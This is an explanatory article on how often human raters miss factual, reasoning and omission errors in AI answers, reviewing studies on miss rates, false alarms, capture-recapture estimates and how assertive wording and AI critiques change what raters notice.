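# Which factual and reasoning errors human raters miss in AI answers

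## What counts as a missed error, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers that are sometimes wrong. The companies that build them pay people to judge those answers, and use the judgments to compare models and train new ones. These raters approve many answers that contain errors, such as a wrong date, an invalid step in a proof, a bug in a program, or a citation to an article that does not exist. Developers care about this because when they train a model on human approval, they also train it on the mistaken approvals.

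### Who rates, and where the ratings go

Raters are people who judge AI answers. Crowd raters do short tasks on an online platform, contractors work on longer projects, often through a broker, and experts have training in the subject they judge. These groups overlap more than they used to. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British crowd-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg. The broker Mercor has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network, according to its chief executive, cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Mercor also recruits "generalists" at $50 an hour to annotate AI search output and look for errors, while a psychiatry specialist can earn up to $350, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their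 jobs*.

Much of the research on missed errors tested less specialised people. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited crd raters on Prolific, asking for native English speakers with clean approval records. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used the contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training, who reported a median of five years' Python programming experience.

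Projects ask raters for different kinds of feedback. The simplest is an overall rating, either a score for one answer or a choice between two, that covers accuracy, clarity, tone and everything else at once. Some projects instead ask for a critique, which is a written list of the answer's faults. Others ask for a verdict on each step of a chain of reasoning or on each atomic claim, a short statement with one checkable piece of information, extracted from a longer answer.

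Overall ratings matter most for training because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, raters score or rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. McAleese and colleagues used this process, modeled on ChatGPT's training, to build a model that writes critiques of code. If a rater gives a wrong answer full marks, the answer enters the training data as an example of a good one. The reward model receives only the rater's score, with no record of whether the rater looked anything up.

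### Four places where an error can drop out

Suppose the fifth paragraph of a six-paragraph answer about a medieval kingdom gives the wrong year for a treaty. One rater skims from the third paragraph onwards and doesn't take in the sentence. Another reads it, finds it plausible and doesn't check it. A third looks up the year, finds an earlier treaty from that year between the same kingdoms, and takes this as confirmation because they don't know the period well enough to tell the two treaties apart. A fourth notices the mistake at once but thinks it trivial in an otherwise helpful answer.

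A rater might give an answer with an error five out of five because they did not read closely, did not check, lacked the knowledge to check properly, or noticed the error and did not penalise it. Nobody can tell which from the score alone, yet the remedies have little in common. More time per task would help a rater who skims but not one who confused two treaties, who needs to be trained or replaced. A rater who noticed the error and forgave it needs only an instruction about how much a factual error should lower the score.

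There is some evidence, mostly indirect, that raters miss errors at each of these points. As for close reading, a contractor called Victoria in bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a client that slashed the time for each task and withheld pay for assignments that ran over. That is one anonymous account, but such a policy clearly gives raters a reason to skim. McAleese and colleagues read contractors' code reviews to see why they caught less than AI critics did. They blamed short reviews first, then missing knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for instance), then the difficulty of some bugs. This was their impression from reading the reviews, and they did not quantify the three causes.

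Errors that raters notice but forgive are the hardest to isolate. Hosking and colleagues had crowd raters score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and had a separate group mark the same outputs for ten types of error. They then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The scorers may have missed the factual errors rather than forgiven them, since other people marked the errors. The marks were probably incomplete as well. In a follow-up, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves and found that crowd raters under-reported factual errors by comparison, though they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

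A better design has the same person list the faults and give the score. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) did this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of passages between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Working alone, raters found a fault in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Other raters, who were shown eight model-written critiques, found a fault in 78% and gave an average of 4.9. The critiques should have changed little if the unaided raters had already seen those faults and forgiven them, so at least part of the leniency seems to have come from faults they had missed. This inference is uncertain because a list of complaints may lower a score whether or not the complaints are fair.

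### Miss rate and false alarm rate

A miss is an error in an answer that the rater does not report, or does not count when judging correctness. The rater who forgave the wrong year missed the error if the question was whether the answer was correct. If the question was how good the answer was overall, a high score does not show whether the rater missed the error.

The miss rate is the number of errors raters miss divided by the number of errors present. A false alarm is a reported error that is not actually an error. When raters give a verdict on each answer or claim, the false alarm rate is the number of correct items they reject divided by the total number of correct items. When raters list faults freely, there is no fixed number of correct items to divide by, so researchers usually give the share of reported faults that are invalid.

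Measuring missed errors requires a reference label for each item, which is the verdict the researcher treats as true. Many studies report simple agreement, the share of items on which the rater's verdict matches the reference label. Agreement can be high even when the rater misses nearly all the errors. In the invented example below, two raters judge 200 answers, of which 180 are correct and 20 are wrong.

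| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved (of 20) | 14 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 180) | 4 | 18 |
| Agreement with reference labels | 91% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 70% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 10% |

Rater A agrees with the labels slightly more often than Rater B but lets through seven times as many wrong answers. Someone who approved all 200 answers without reading them would agree with 90% of the labels. The problem grows as models improve, because if only two of the 200 answers were wrong, the same person would reach 99%.

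Counting the errors that a rater reports is also unreliable. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gives an example with an AI judge, a language model that rates or checks text in place of a person. The judge, GPT-4o, checked a passage that contained four language errors. It reported one error when the prompt gave no hint about the number, and exactly six when the prompt suggested six. The second count was closer to four, but five of the six reported errors were trivial or not errors at all.

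Saunders and colleagues measured both missed flaws and false alarms among human raters. They had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw, then asked other raters to list every fault they could find. Unaided raters reported the intended flaw 27% of the time (standard error 5 points), a miss rate of about 73%. The summary writers judged 73% of all reported faults valid, so roughly a quarter were false alarms. Raters who saw model-written critiques found the intended flaw 45% of the time, and the share of valid faults stayed about the same at 71%. People wrote these flaws to mislead, so the figures do not apply directly to errors that a model makes by itself. The instructions may also have affected the results, because raters had to read only as much of the source text as they needed.

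### Where the reference labels come from

Saunders and colleagues knew the right answer because they had commissioned the error. A planted error is one that somebody puts into an answer on purpose, so the researcher knows exactly where and what it is. A natural error is one the model made unprompted. Whoever plants an error also decides how hard it is to find, and sources disagree on whether planted errors are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, cite an argument from 1984 that planted software defects are much easier to find than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs their contractors had planted to fool an AI critic were harder to find than natural bugs. However, a rater had already caught the natural bugs in their study, which makes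 them easier than natural bugs in general. A miss rate on planted errors is therefore best read as describing only those errors, unless the study also shows that they resemble the errors models make.

Expert re-checking avoids this because it works on natural errors, but experts miss errors too. An error that both the rater and the expert miss is recorded as a correct answer, which makes the rater's miss rate look lower than it is. An error that only the rater catches is recorded as a false alarm. Re-checking by someone with no more expertise than the first rater is weaker still. McAleese and colleagues looked at ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had called flawless. A second contractor, working without a critique, rated only 6% of them poorly. Among answers where an AI critic had flagged a problem, contractors who could read its critique substantially marked down 24%. This comparison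 somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Even so, a lone second reader probably doesn't find most of what a first reader missed.

Automatic checks can find errors in programs and in some mathematics. Executable tests run the code and compare its output with the correct output, so the result depends on the attention and knowledge of whoever wrote the tests. A program with a security hole passes if no test checks for it, and a correct program fails if a test requires one particular format. Saunders and colleagues wrote complete automatic checks for tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers or putting words in alphabetical order. These labels are close to perfect, but people rarely hire raters to check such simple tasks.

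The remaining method, adjudication, is to collect two verdicts on every item and have a third person or a panel settle the items on which they differ. This concentrates effort on items that are visibly in doubt, but no one rechecks the items on which the verdicts agree, including those that both parties got wrong in the same way. Researchers who use adjudicated labels therefore can't tell from the labels alone how many errors remain among the agreed items.

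### Estimating the errors nobody found

Biologists have a method for a very similar problem. To count the fish in a lake they catch some, mark them, put them back, and later see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With raters in place of catches, let n1 be the number of errors that one rater finds, n2 the number that another finds, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

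N = n1 × n2 / m.

If one rater finds 12 errors and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain that neither found.

Klazar (2025) explains the reasoning in *Cardinalities in proofreading* and credits it to the mathematician George Pólya. If a text has e errors and two proofreaders notice each one with probabilities p and q, the first finds about pe errors and the second about qe. If they work independently, they find about pqe errors in common. Multiplying pe by qe and dividing by pqe cancels the unknown probabilities and leaves e. In the example, p is estimated at 6/10, since the first rater found six of the second rater's ten errors, and q at 6/12. Klazar proves that as the number of errors grows, the estimate almost always falls within any chosen percentage of the true number. His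 bound is crude, however. With detection rates like these and a tolerance of 20%, it guarantees nothing until a text has more than 9,000 errors, so the case for using the formula on a single AI answer depends on how plausible its assumptions are.

The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which is doubtful. Suppose two raters check answers containing 40 errors. Twenty are obvious, and each rater catches 90% of them. The other 20 need specialist knowledge, and each rater catches 10% of them. Each rater then finds 18 obvious errors and 2 obscure ones. On average, 16.4 of the errors they find are the same, nearly all of them obvious, so the formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 errors in total. Together the raters have found almost 24 different errors, so by this estimate they have found nearly all of them, but about 16 remain. The estimate is too low because the raters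 miss the same kinds of error, even though they work independently, and this increases the overlap.

Other conditions raise the estimate. Raters who specialise in different kinds of error will find few of the same errors. False alarms have a similar effect because two raters rarely flag the same one, so they need to be removed before the estimate is calculated. In the first example, if 3 of one rater's 12 errors and 2 of the other's 10 were false alarms, and the 6 shared errors were all real, removing the false alarms would lower the estimate from 20 to 9 × 8 / 6 = 12.

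Software engineers have used this method, which biologists call capture-recapture, for half a century. Briand and colleagues trace it to Mills, who in 1972 planted artificial defects in a program before testing. If testers find half of the planted defects, they have presumably found half of the real ones too, provided both kinds are equally hard to find. In 1973 Basin replaced the planted defects with a second tester. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's arrival in software inspection, where several people read the same document for faults, to 1992. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applied it to bug reports from crowd workers.

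Studies of software inspection have also tested capture-recapture estimates against a known number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, found that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults. Their inspectors were reading a text with spelling and grammar errors, a task fairly close to rating AI answers. Briand and colleagues used data from software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, who had read eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. They formed teams of every size from two to six and compared the estimates with the known totals. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the formula met their standard of a typical error within 20% in either direction. With three inspectors, the best version was typically 27% too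 low. They recommend using at least four inspectors and a version of the formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

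## Which kinds are missed most when the same raters judge several kinds?

Miss rates for code bugs in one study and factual errors in another don't show which kind is harder to catch, because the raters, texts, pay and instructions differed. A fair comparison needs one pool of raters who looked for several kinds of error in the same texts. Few studies have this design, and the most detailed ones date from 2021 to 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now. In the two that counted the most kinds of error, raters noticed irrelevant text more reliably than false statements.

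### Which errors lower the overall score

Hosking and colleagues chose ten types of error that can occur in almost any answer. Four concern whether the answer does the task: refusing a reasonable request, going off topic, ignoring format or length requirements, and acting as if the chatbot were a person. Three concern the writing: poor grammar or spelling, repetition, and self-contradiction. The others are harmful content, factual errors, and inconsistency with the request, such as a summary that changes what the article said. The prompts asked for news summaries, product descriptions, and how-to instructions. Four models from 2023 wrote most of the answers, and people wrote the rest. Four raters checked each answer for errors, and the study used the majority verdict.

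To see how much each type mattered to the separate group who gave overall scores, the researchers fitted a Lasso regression. Like ordinary regression, it predicts the score from the errors:

score ≈ b + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + w10x10

Here x1 is 1 if raters marked the first type of error and 0 if they did not, and w1 is the associated change in score. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise prediction error. Lasso minimises prediction error plus a penalty, α(|w1| + … + |w10|), which shrinks the weights and sets some to exactly zero. With α = 0.01, Hosking and colleagues found nonzero weights for six of the ten error types. Factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller weights than refusals, even though raters marked factual errors in 6.0% of answers, inconsistency in 5.7% and refusals in 1.9%, averaged over the five sources of answers.

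The four zero weights are weak evidence that raters ignored those errors. In the standard form of Lasso, if the error types occur independently, each weight shrinks by α / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of answers with that error. For an error in 1% of answers, such as harmful content, that is about one point on the five-point scale, so raters could have taken off almost a full point for harmful content and the method would still have shown no effect. The weight shrinks by about half a point for refusals and about 0.2 for factual errors. Refusals had the largest weight even after shrinking more, so the shrinkage does not explain why factual errors ranked so far below them.

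The people who marked errors also gave overall scores, and for almost every type of error their scores tracked the marks more closely than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, meaning that raters who have just looked for faults give them more weight. Some of the difference would probably appear without priming, because the same people supplied both the marks and the scores.

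Raters also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals. Five people judged each of 200 pairs of answers, and the researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. Raters can recognize a refusal by reading the answer, but they have to look up a date to know whether it is right. The instructions asked them to use Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was £0.60 per pair and median earnings were over £13 an hour. This implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading the prompt and both answers and checking each answer for every type of error.

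### Crowd marks against the researchers' own

Agreement between raters does not show which of them is right. The second experiment is more useful for that. Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new answers, some with no style instruction and others with a hidden instruction to be cautious, assertive, simple or complex. They dropped the three rarest types of error from the checklist, collected crowd marks as before, and marked 300 examples of each remaining type themselves. The table averages their published rates, which exclude answers that refused the request, over the five styles.

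| Type of error | Answers crowd raters marked | Answers the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.6% | 20.2% |
| Inconsistency with the request | 4.5% | 15.2% |
| Repetition | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Irrelevance | 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Wrong format or length | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Self-contradiction | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Crowd raters reported irrelevance more often than factual errors, but the researchers found three times as many answers with factual errors as with irrelevant material. If every problem the crowd raters reported was real, they missed about 77% of the answers with factual errors, 72% of those with repetition and 70% of those with inconsistency. These are estimates, because the crowd rates appear to cover all the answers and the researchers' rates only a subset.

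The majority rule probably makes the raters look worse at noticing errors than they were individually. If one rater in four noticed a wrong fact, the majority still judged that the answer had no factual error. Raters agreed relatively little on factual errors, which suggests that this happened fairly often.

On the other hand, false alarms may make the estimated miss rate too low. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it more often for factual errors and self-contradiction, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression led raters to assume the answer contained errors. If so, some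 of the 4.6% in the table are false alarms, and the true miss rate for factual errors is higher than 77%.

The result for repetition is surprising, because a rater can see repetition without looking anything up. The gap was widest in the complex answers, where the researchers marked repetition in 15.2% and the crowd in 3.2%. Perhaps elaborate wording hides repetition. The researchers may also have counted more things as repetition, which is more a matter of judgment than a wrong date is. There is very little data on self-contradiction, since 1.1% of about 300 answers is about three answers.

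### Assertive answers

The cautious instruction told the model to write as if it did not know the topic, and the assertive one told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Raters saw neither instruction. The researchers marked factual errors in 12.5% of the cautious answers and 24.6% of the assertive ones, while crowd raters marked them in 7.1% and 2.2%. The rough miss rate for factual errors therefore rises from 43% in the cautious answers to 91% in the assertive ones. For inconsistency with the request, it rises from 42% to 87%.

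The samples are too small for the exact figures to carry much weight. The 300 examples are split among five styles, which leaves about 60 for each, and fewer for the cautious style, where refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers. The researchers' 24.6% and 12.5% therefore correspond to about 14 and 6 answers. Even so, the gap between crowd and researchers is large in the assertive answers, and it appears for both types of error.

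It is unclear whether the tone caused the misses, because the instructions affected more than tone. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. The errors in the assertive answers may also have been of a kind that is harder to spot. An experiment could settle this by keeping one false statement fixed and changing only the tone of the text around it. There is some support for tone as the cause. A third group scored how assertive each answer was, and crowd raters marked fewer errors in answers that sounded more assertive, whether or not the model had received a style instruction.

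Complex language had no comparable effect on factual errors. The crowd marked factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones, while the researchers marked them in 25.0% and 18.6%, so the crowd missed most of the errors in both. Crowd raters gave higher overall scores to answers that sounded assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or complex (0.53), though good answers may also sound more assertive to people.

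### How often one rater finds what others find

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) had crowd raters highlight the words that were wrong, choose an error type and explain the problem, a method they called Scarecrow. Researchers can then see whether two raters had the same sentence in mind, which they can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict on a whole answer. Ten raters marked each of about 1,300 news-style paragraphs, most written by GPT-3 and its predecessors and some by journalists.

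These raters were better prepared than most. Each earned $40 for a training course and had to score at least 90 out of 100 to continue. A typical rater then spent about three and a half minutes on a paragraph. Even in the course's final exercise, raters could miss two of the seven errors and still get full marks.

Dou and colleagues measured how complete one rater's marks were by comparing them with the combined marks of the other nine. Recall is the share of the words the other nine marked that this rater also marked with the same error type. Precision is the share of the words this rater marked that the other nine also marked with the same error type.

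| Error type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant (repeats itself) | 35% | 88% |
| Off-prompt (unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it) | 31% | 88% |
| Incoherent | 15% | 69% |
| Bad math | 14% | 72% |
| Self-contradiction | 9% | 51% |
| Grammar and usage | 4% | 30% |
| Encyclopedic (a fact the rater knows is wrong) | 3% | 22% |
| Commonsense (violates basic knowledge of the world) | 2% | 17% |

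A recall of 3% does not mean a miss rate of 97%, because nine people mark far more than one person does, some of their marks are false alarms, and two raters who notice the same problem may highlight different words or choose different labels. These problems affect every row, so the order of the rows is more informative than the numbers. A rater was about ten times as likely to share the others' marks for redundancy or off-prompt text as for encyclopedic errors.

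Dou and colleagues describe a single rater as having high precision and low recall. That description fits redundant and off-prompt text well, but it fits encyclopedic and commonsense errors poorly, because most of the words that one rater marked as these errors were not marked that way by any of the other nine. Without a reference label, we can't tell whether that rater was wrong or was the only one who knew the fact.

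Raters were told not to look anything up, which partly explains the low figure for encyclopedic errors. They labelled a statement encyclopedic if they knew it was false, and "Needs Google" if they would have needed a search to tell. On a typical set of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, the ten raters made about 483 "Needs Google" marks and about 14 encyclopedic ones, a ratio of roughly 35 to 1. Raters used "Needs Google" most on articles written by journalists, which contain many claims a reader can't verify without a search, so the label is not itself a sign of error.

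High agreement is misleading here too. Encyclopedic errors scored 0.98 on Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic that corrects for chance, because all ten raters left nearly every word unmarked. A second rater marked only 12% of the words that at least one rater had marked as encyclopedic errors. For off-prompt text, alpha was lower, at 0.71, but that share was 61%.

Repetition was the easiest type of error for Scarecrow's raters to catch, but raters in the Hosking experiment seem to have missed it often. The difference may come from the models studied. GPT-2 and GPT-3 often repeated themselves crudely, sometimes in the same words, while the chat models of 2023 may have repeated ideas in new wording. Scarecrow's raters also had hours of training and much more time for each paragraph.

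### What newer studies add

Human annotators still disagree about where the errors are, even when the models are better. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two sets of human error marks on the same summaries. The totals were similar, at 176 and 154 marks in one part of the data and 144 and 161 in the other, but the marks often fell in different places. The study measured their overlap with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 when two sets match perfectly. F1 was between 0.11 and 0.20 when the error type had to match, and between 0.28 and 0.34 when any overlapping mark counted. So the annotators disagreed about how to classify errors, but they disagreed even more about which words were wrong.

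Some of that disagreement is surely a matter of taste, but missed errors also contribute. Translation researchers use a scheme called MQM, in which raters mark each error in a translated text. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) gave marked translations to raters for a second pass. Raters changed their own earlier marks least, other people's marks more, and an automatic system's marks most. Finding errors that the first pass had missed seems to have been one of the main benefits of the second.

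These studies show how inconsistent human marks are, but they do not rank the kinds of error by miss rate. A ranking needs reference labels for many texts, and those labels are expensive. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, came close to a suitable design. They hired Prolific raters who had passed a qualification task to mark six categories of error in 1,200 short texts. Models had written the texts, which were weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, from structured data. To check the raters, the researchers marked only 12 further texts themselves, which is too few to estimate a separate miss rate for each category. Their main conclusion is that language models make annotation errors at about the same rate as skilled crowd raters.

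Experts seem to notice different errors. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) studied answers to scholarly questions. In its first phase, a software developer and subject experts on the research team catalogued 49 specific errors. Only 20 were on both lists, while 14 were only on the developer's and 15 only on the experts'. In the second phase, ten other experts reviewed answers without seeing the catalogue, and all ten commented on some form of incorrect answer. Several pointed out that the model had confused technical concepts. This suggests that factual errors stand out more to people who know the subject, although the study did not measure how many the experts missed.

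### Omissions and minor faults

Scarecrow's raters could only highlight words that were on the page, and Hosking's ten types did not include leaving out something important, so we can learn little about omissions from either study. Saunders and colleagues could study omissions because their contractors listed faults in summaries and labeled each one as coverage (missing information), accuracy, coherence or other. One summary in their data described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but did not mention that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. A reader who didn't know the story would see nothing wrong with that summary.

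The contractors also graded each fault as minor, medium, major or critical. When they saw eight model-written critiques alongside a summary, they reported more faults at every severity level and in every category. Reports of minor faults and missing information increased most, while reports of accuracy errors and of major or critical faults increased less.

The mix of critiques the model wrote could make it look as if unaided raters mostly miss omissions and trivia, even if they don't. Most of the critiques were about missing information, so raters had more suggestions of that kind to adopt. Some were also very minor. For a summary of a political speech, the model offered several versions of the complaint that "principals" should be "principles". The planted flaws might have given a cleaner comparison, since the writers were told to plant both inaccuracies and omissions, but Saunders and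 colleagues report only one detection rate for all of them together.

Without help, that rate was only 27%, even though the contractors had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover every possible fault at least 90% of the time. They took about six minutes per summary with or without the critiques, so the critiques did not work by making them spend longer.

The critiques may merely have persuaded raters to accept complaints they should have rejected, since raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted and reported more faults when they were shown more critiques. In an earlier trial, raters reported 0.74 faults per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

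The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged which reported faults were valid, and their verdicts partly answer the objection. When raters saw critiques, the average number of valid faults they reported per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of reported faults judged valid barely changed. This implies that invalid faults also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The sceptic is right that raters who saw critiques raised more false alarms, but they also found about two extra valid faults for each extra invalid one. The higher detection rate for planted flaws is stronger evidence, because raters got credit only for reporting the problem the writer had planted. However, the writers came from the same pool of contractors as the raters, so they may have shared some gaps in knowledge.

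AI reviewers also struggle with omissions in some settings. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 of the errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He did not count false alarms, so the systems may also have raised many invalid complaints. Saunders' critic, by contrast, mostly complained about missing information. This may be because it could compare the summary with the full passage, while Litvak's reviewers had only the altered paper and had to infer that something was missing.

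## Do raters notice wrong numbers, names and dates?

Raters can compare a wrong number or name with a source because, unlike an omission, it appears in the text. How often they catch one depends heavily on the conditions. Crowd raters who compared chatbot answers barely penalised invented names and wrong numbers, but three carefully screened raters who had the correct figures each found more than 80% of the known errors in basketball reports.

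### Wrong details in chatbot answers

In *Style Over Substance* (2023), Wu and Aji used 40 general questions from a public set of 80, leaving out mathematics, coding and creative writing so that ordinary readers could judge the answers. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, one had a single minor factual error, one had about three minor errors and one had about three major errors. The other two were factually correct but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested errors, so the researchers reviewed every answer and edited where necessary.

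The minor errors were mainly invented names and wrong numbers. When the topic was how to deal with stress, the answer with minor errors recommended sleeping for 10 hours and meditating with "a professional like John Zen". The answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every version with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. The 377 crowd raters, all in the United States and with long, clean work records, chose the better answer or declared a tie. They could not submit a verdict in the first 20 seconds. A second group of 20 people judged 200 of the comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji call this group experts, but its members needed only a master's degree from an English-speaking country, with no subject specified, so "graduates" describes them better.

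Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each version starts at 1000. After a comparison, its rating changes by 32 × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For a version rated d points above its opponent, the expected result is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The same formula converts the gap between two final ratings into an expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. Crowd raters put the correct 100-word answer at 1091 and the one with a single minor error at 1074, which gives the correct answer an expected win rate of 52%. The graduates' ratings (1162 against 1137) give 54%, and GPT-4's ratings as an AI judge (1482 against 1415) give 60%.

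| Expected win rate of the correct 100-word answer against | Crowd raters | Graduates | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same length with one minor error | 52% | 54% | 60% |
| the same length with about three minor errors | 58% | 69% | 83% |
| the same length with about three major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| a correct answer of about 50 words | 67% | 68% | 90% |

Raters who noticed no errors and had no other reason to prefer either answer would choose the correct one half the time. If they did, and everyone who noticed the errors chose the correct answer, a win rate of 59% would mean that about one crowd rater in five noticed the major errors, and 52% would mean that about one in twenty noticed the minor one. These figures are illustrations, not measured miss rates, because some raters may have noticed an error and still preferred the answer containing it.

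The crowd raters favoured the longer of two correct answers about two times in three, so they were not simply clicking at random. Their ratings imply that they would choose a long answer with about three major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time. They rated the answers with minor errors (1032) and major errors (1025) almost the same. Raters didn't need a search engine to doubt Floga, so failure to look things up can't be the whole explanation, and many probably did not read closely.

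The smallest gaps could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a gap between two crowd ratings is about 15 points, so the 17-point gap for a single minor error is compatible with no effect. The gaps of 59 and 66 points for several errors are too large to dismiss as chance. For the graduates, the standard error is nearer 75 points because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Their 25-point gap is therefore very weak evidence of an effect, but their 270-point gap for major errors is probably real.

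### Asking about accuracy alone

Crowd raters might have noticed the wrong names and numbers but cared more about a full answer. In a second round, Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. A rater who had noticed an error but forgiven it should now have marked the answer down for accuracy.

The crowd raters' verdicts hardly changed when they judged accuracy alone. They scored the short correct answer at 963 and the short answer with several major errors at 955, which gives the correct answer an expected win rate of 51%. They scored the long answer with one minor error higher than both, at 1026, as if a longer answer were more accurate. Asking about accuracy separately did help GPT-4, which ranked the short correct answer above the long one with about three minor errors, after ranking it below that answer in its overall verdicts. Most crowd raters seem not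 to have noticed the errors, although some may have ticked the same choice for all three questions without much thought.

One reason to be careful with this study is that agreement between the groups was very low. Cohen's kappa, another agreement statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.08 between crowd raters and graduates, and at most 0.14 between either group and either of the two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Between the AI judges it was 0.51. A good part of the human verdicts was therefore noise, which pulls win rates towards 50% whether or not raters noticed the errors.

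GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch, so the correct and flawed answers differed in more than the error. Some of the minor errors hardly count as errors. For example, the stress answer also suggested running a marathon, which is odd advice but not a false statement. Wu and Aji give no separate results for names and numbers. The errors were planted using a 2023 model, so the results may not apply to errors that newer models make naturally.

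### Reports written from tables of figures

To check a claim about a meditation teacher, a rater has to search and then decide what a lack of results means. A basketball report is much easier to check because public statistics give each player's points, rebounds and minutes. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) used such reports to develop a method for finding as many factual errors in a text as possible. Three language systems published between 2017 and 2020, before ChatGPT, wrote the reports from tables of game statistics.

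Raters highlight each mistake, correct it where they can, and put it in one of six categories. Wrong numbers include numbers written as words, and wrong names include teams, places and days of the week. A wrong word is a mistake such as "led" for a player who did not lead. A context error is a statement that is literally true but misleads because of what surrounds it. Raters use "not checkable" for claims that would take too long to verify or that nobody could verify, and "other" as a last resort.

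Thomson and Reiter recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform. To qualify, candidates had to find at least 70% of the errors in a text the researchers had already checked. Of the 18 people who tried, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three were men who regularly played or watched basketball. They earned about $20 an hour and had about 25 minutes for each report, which averaged 289 words. At least two of them normally had to agree on an error for it to enter the final list.

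The 21 reports contained 418 errors by this method, about 20 each. The table shows the errors in the four main categories that one of the three raters did not mark.

| Kind of error | Errors on the list | One rater left it unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 184 | 42 (23%) |
| Wrong name or day | 105 | 21 (20%) |
| Wrong word | 80 | 27 (34%) |
| Context error | 19 | 9 (47%) |

Thomson and Reiter judged that in most of these cases the rater had overlooked a real error. Three people could have missed each error, so dividing by three gives a miss rate per rater of about 8% for numbers, 7% for names, 11% for words and 16% for context errors. A rater can check a number or a name against the statistics, but whether a player "led" his team depends partly on whether rebounds and assists count as well as points.

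Days of the week are the nearest thing to dates in this research, and the systems often got them wrong. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, counted 128 wrong days in 60 reports, against 474 wrong numbers of all kinds. The systems tended to end a report with the opponent and day of the next game, although they had no data about that game. There is no separate figure for how often raters missed wrong days. Raters may also have learned to distrust the last sentence, which would make these errors easier to catch than a wrong date in the middle of an ordinary answer.

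### How complete is the list of errors?

Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, later measured the three raters individually on 90 reports. The raters missed 18%, 13% and 18% of the roughly 1,800 listed errors. These rates are higher than the 2020 figures, perhaps because a rater who marked the same mistake in a different way now counted as having missed it.

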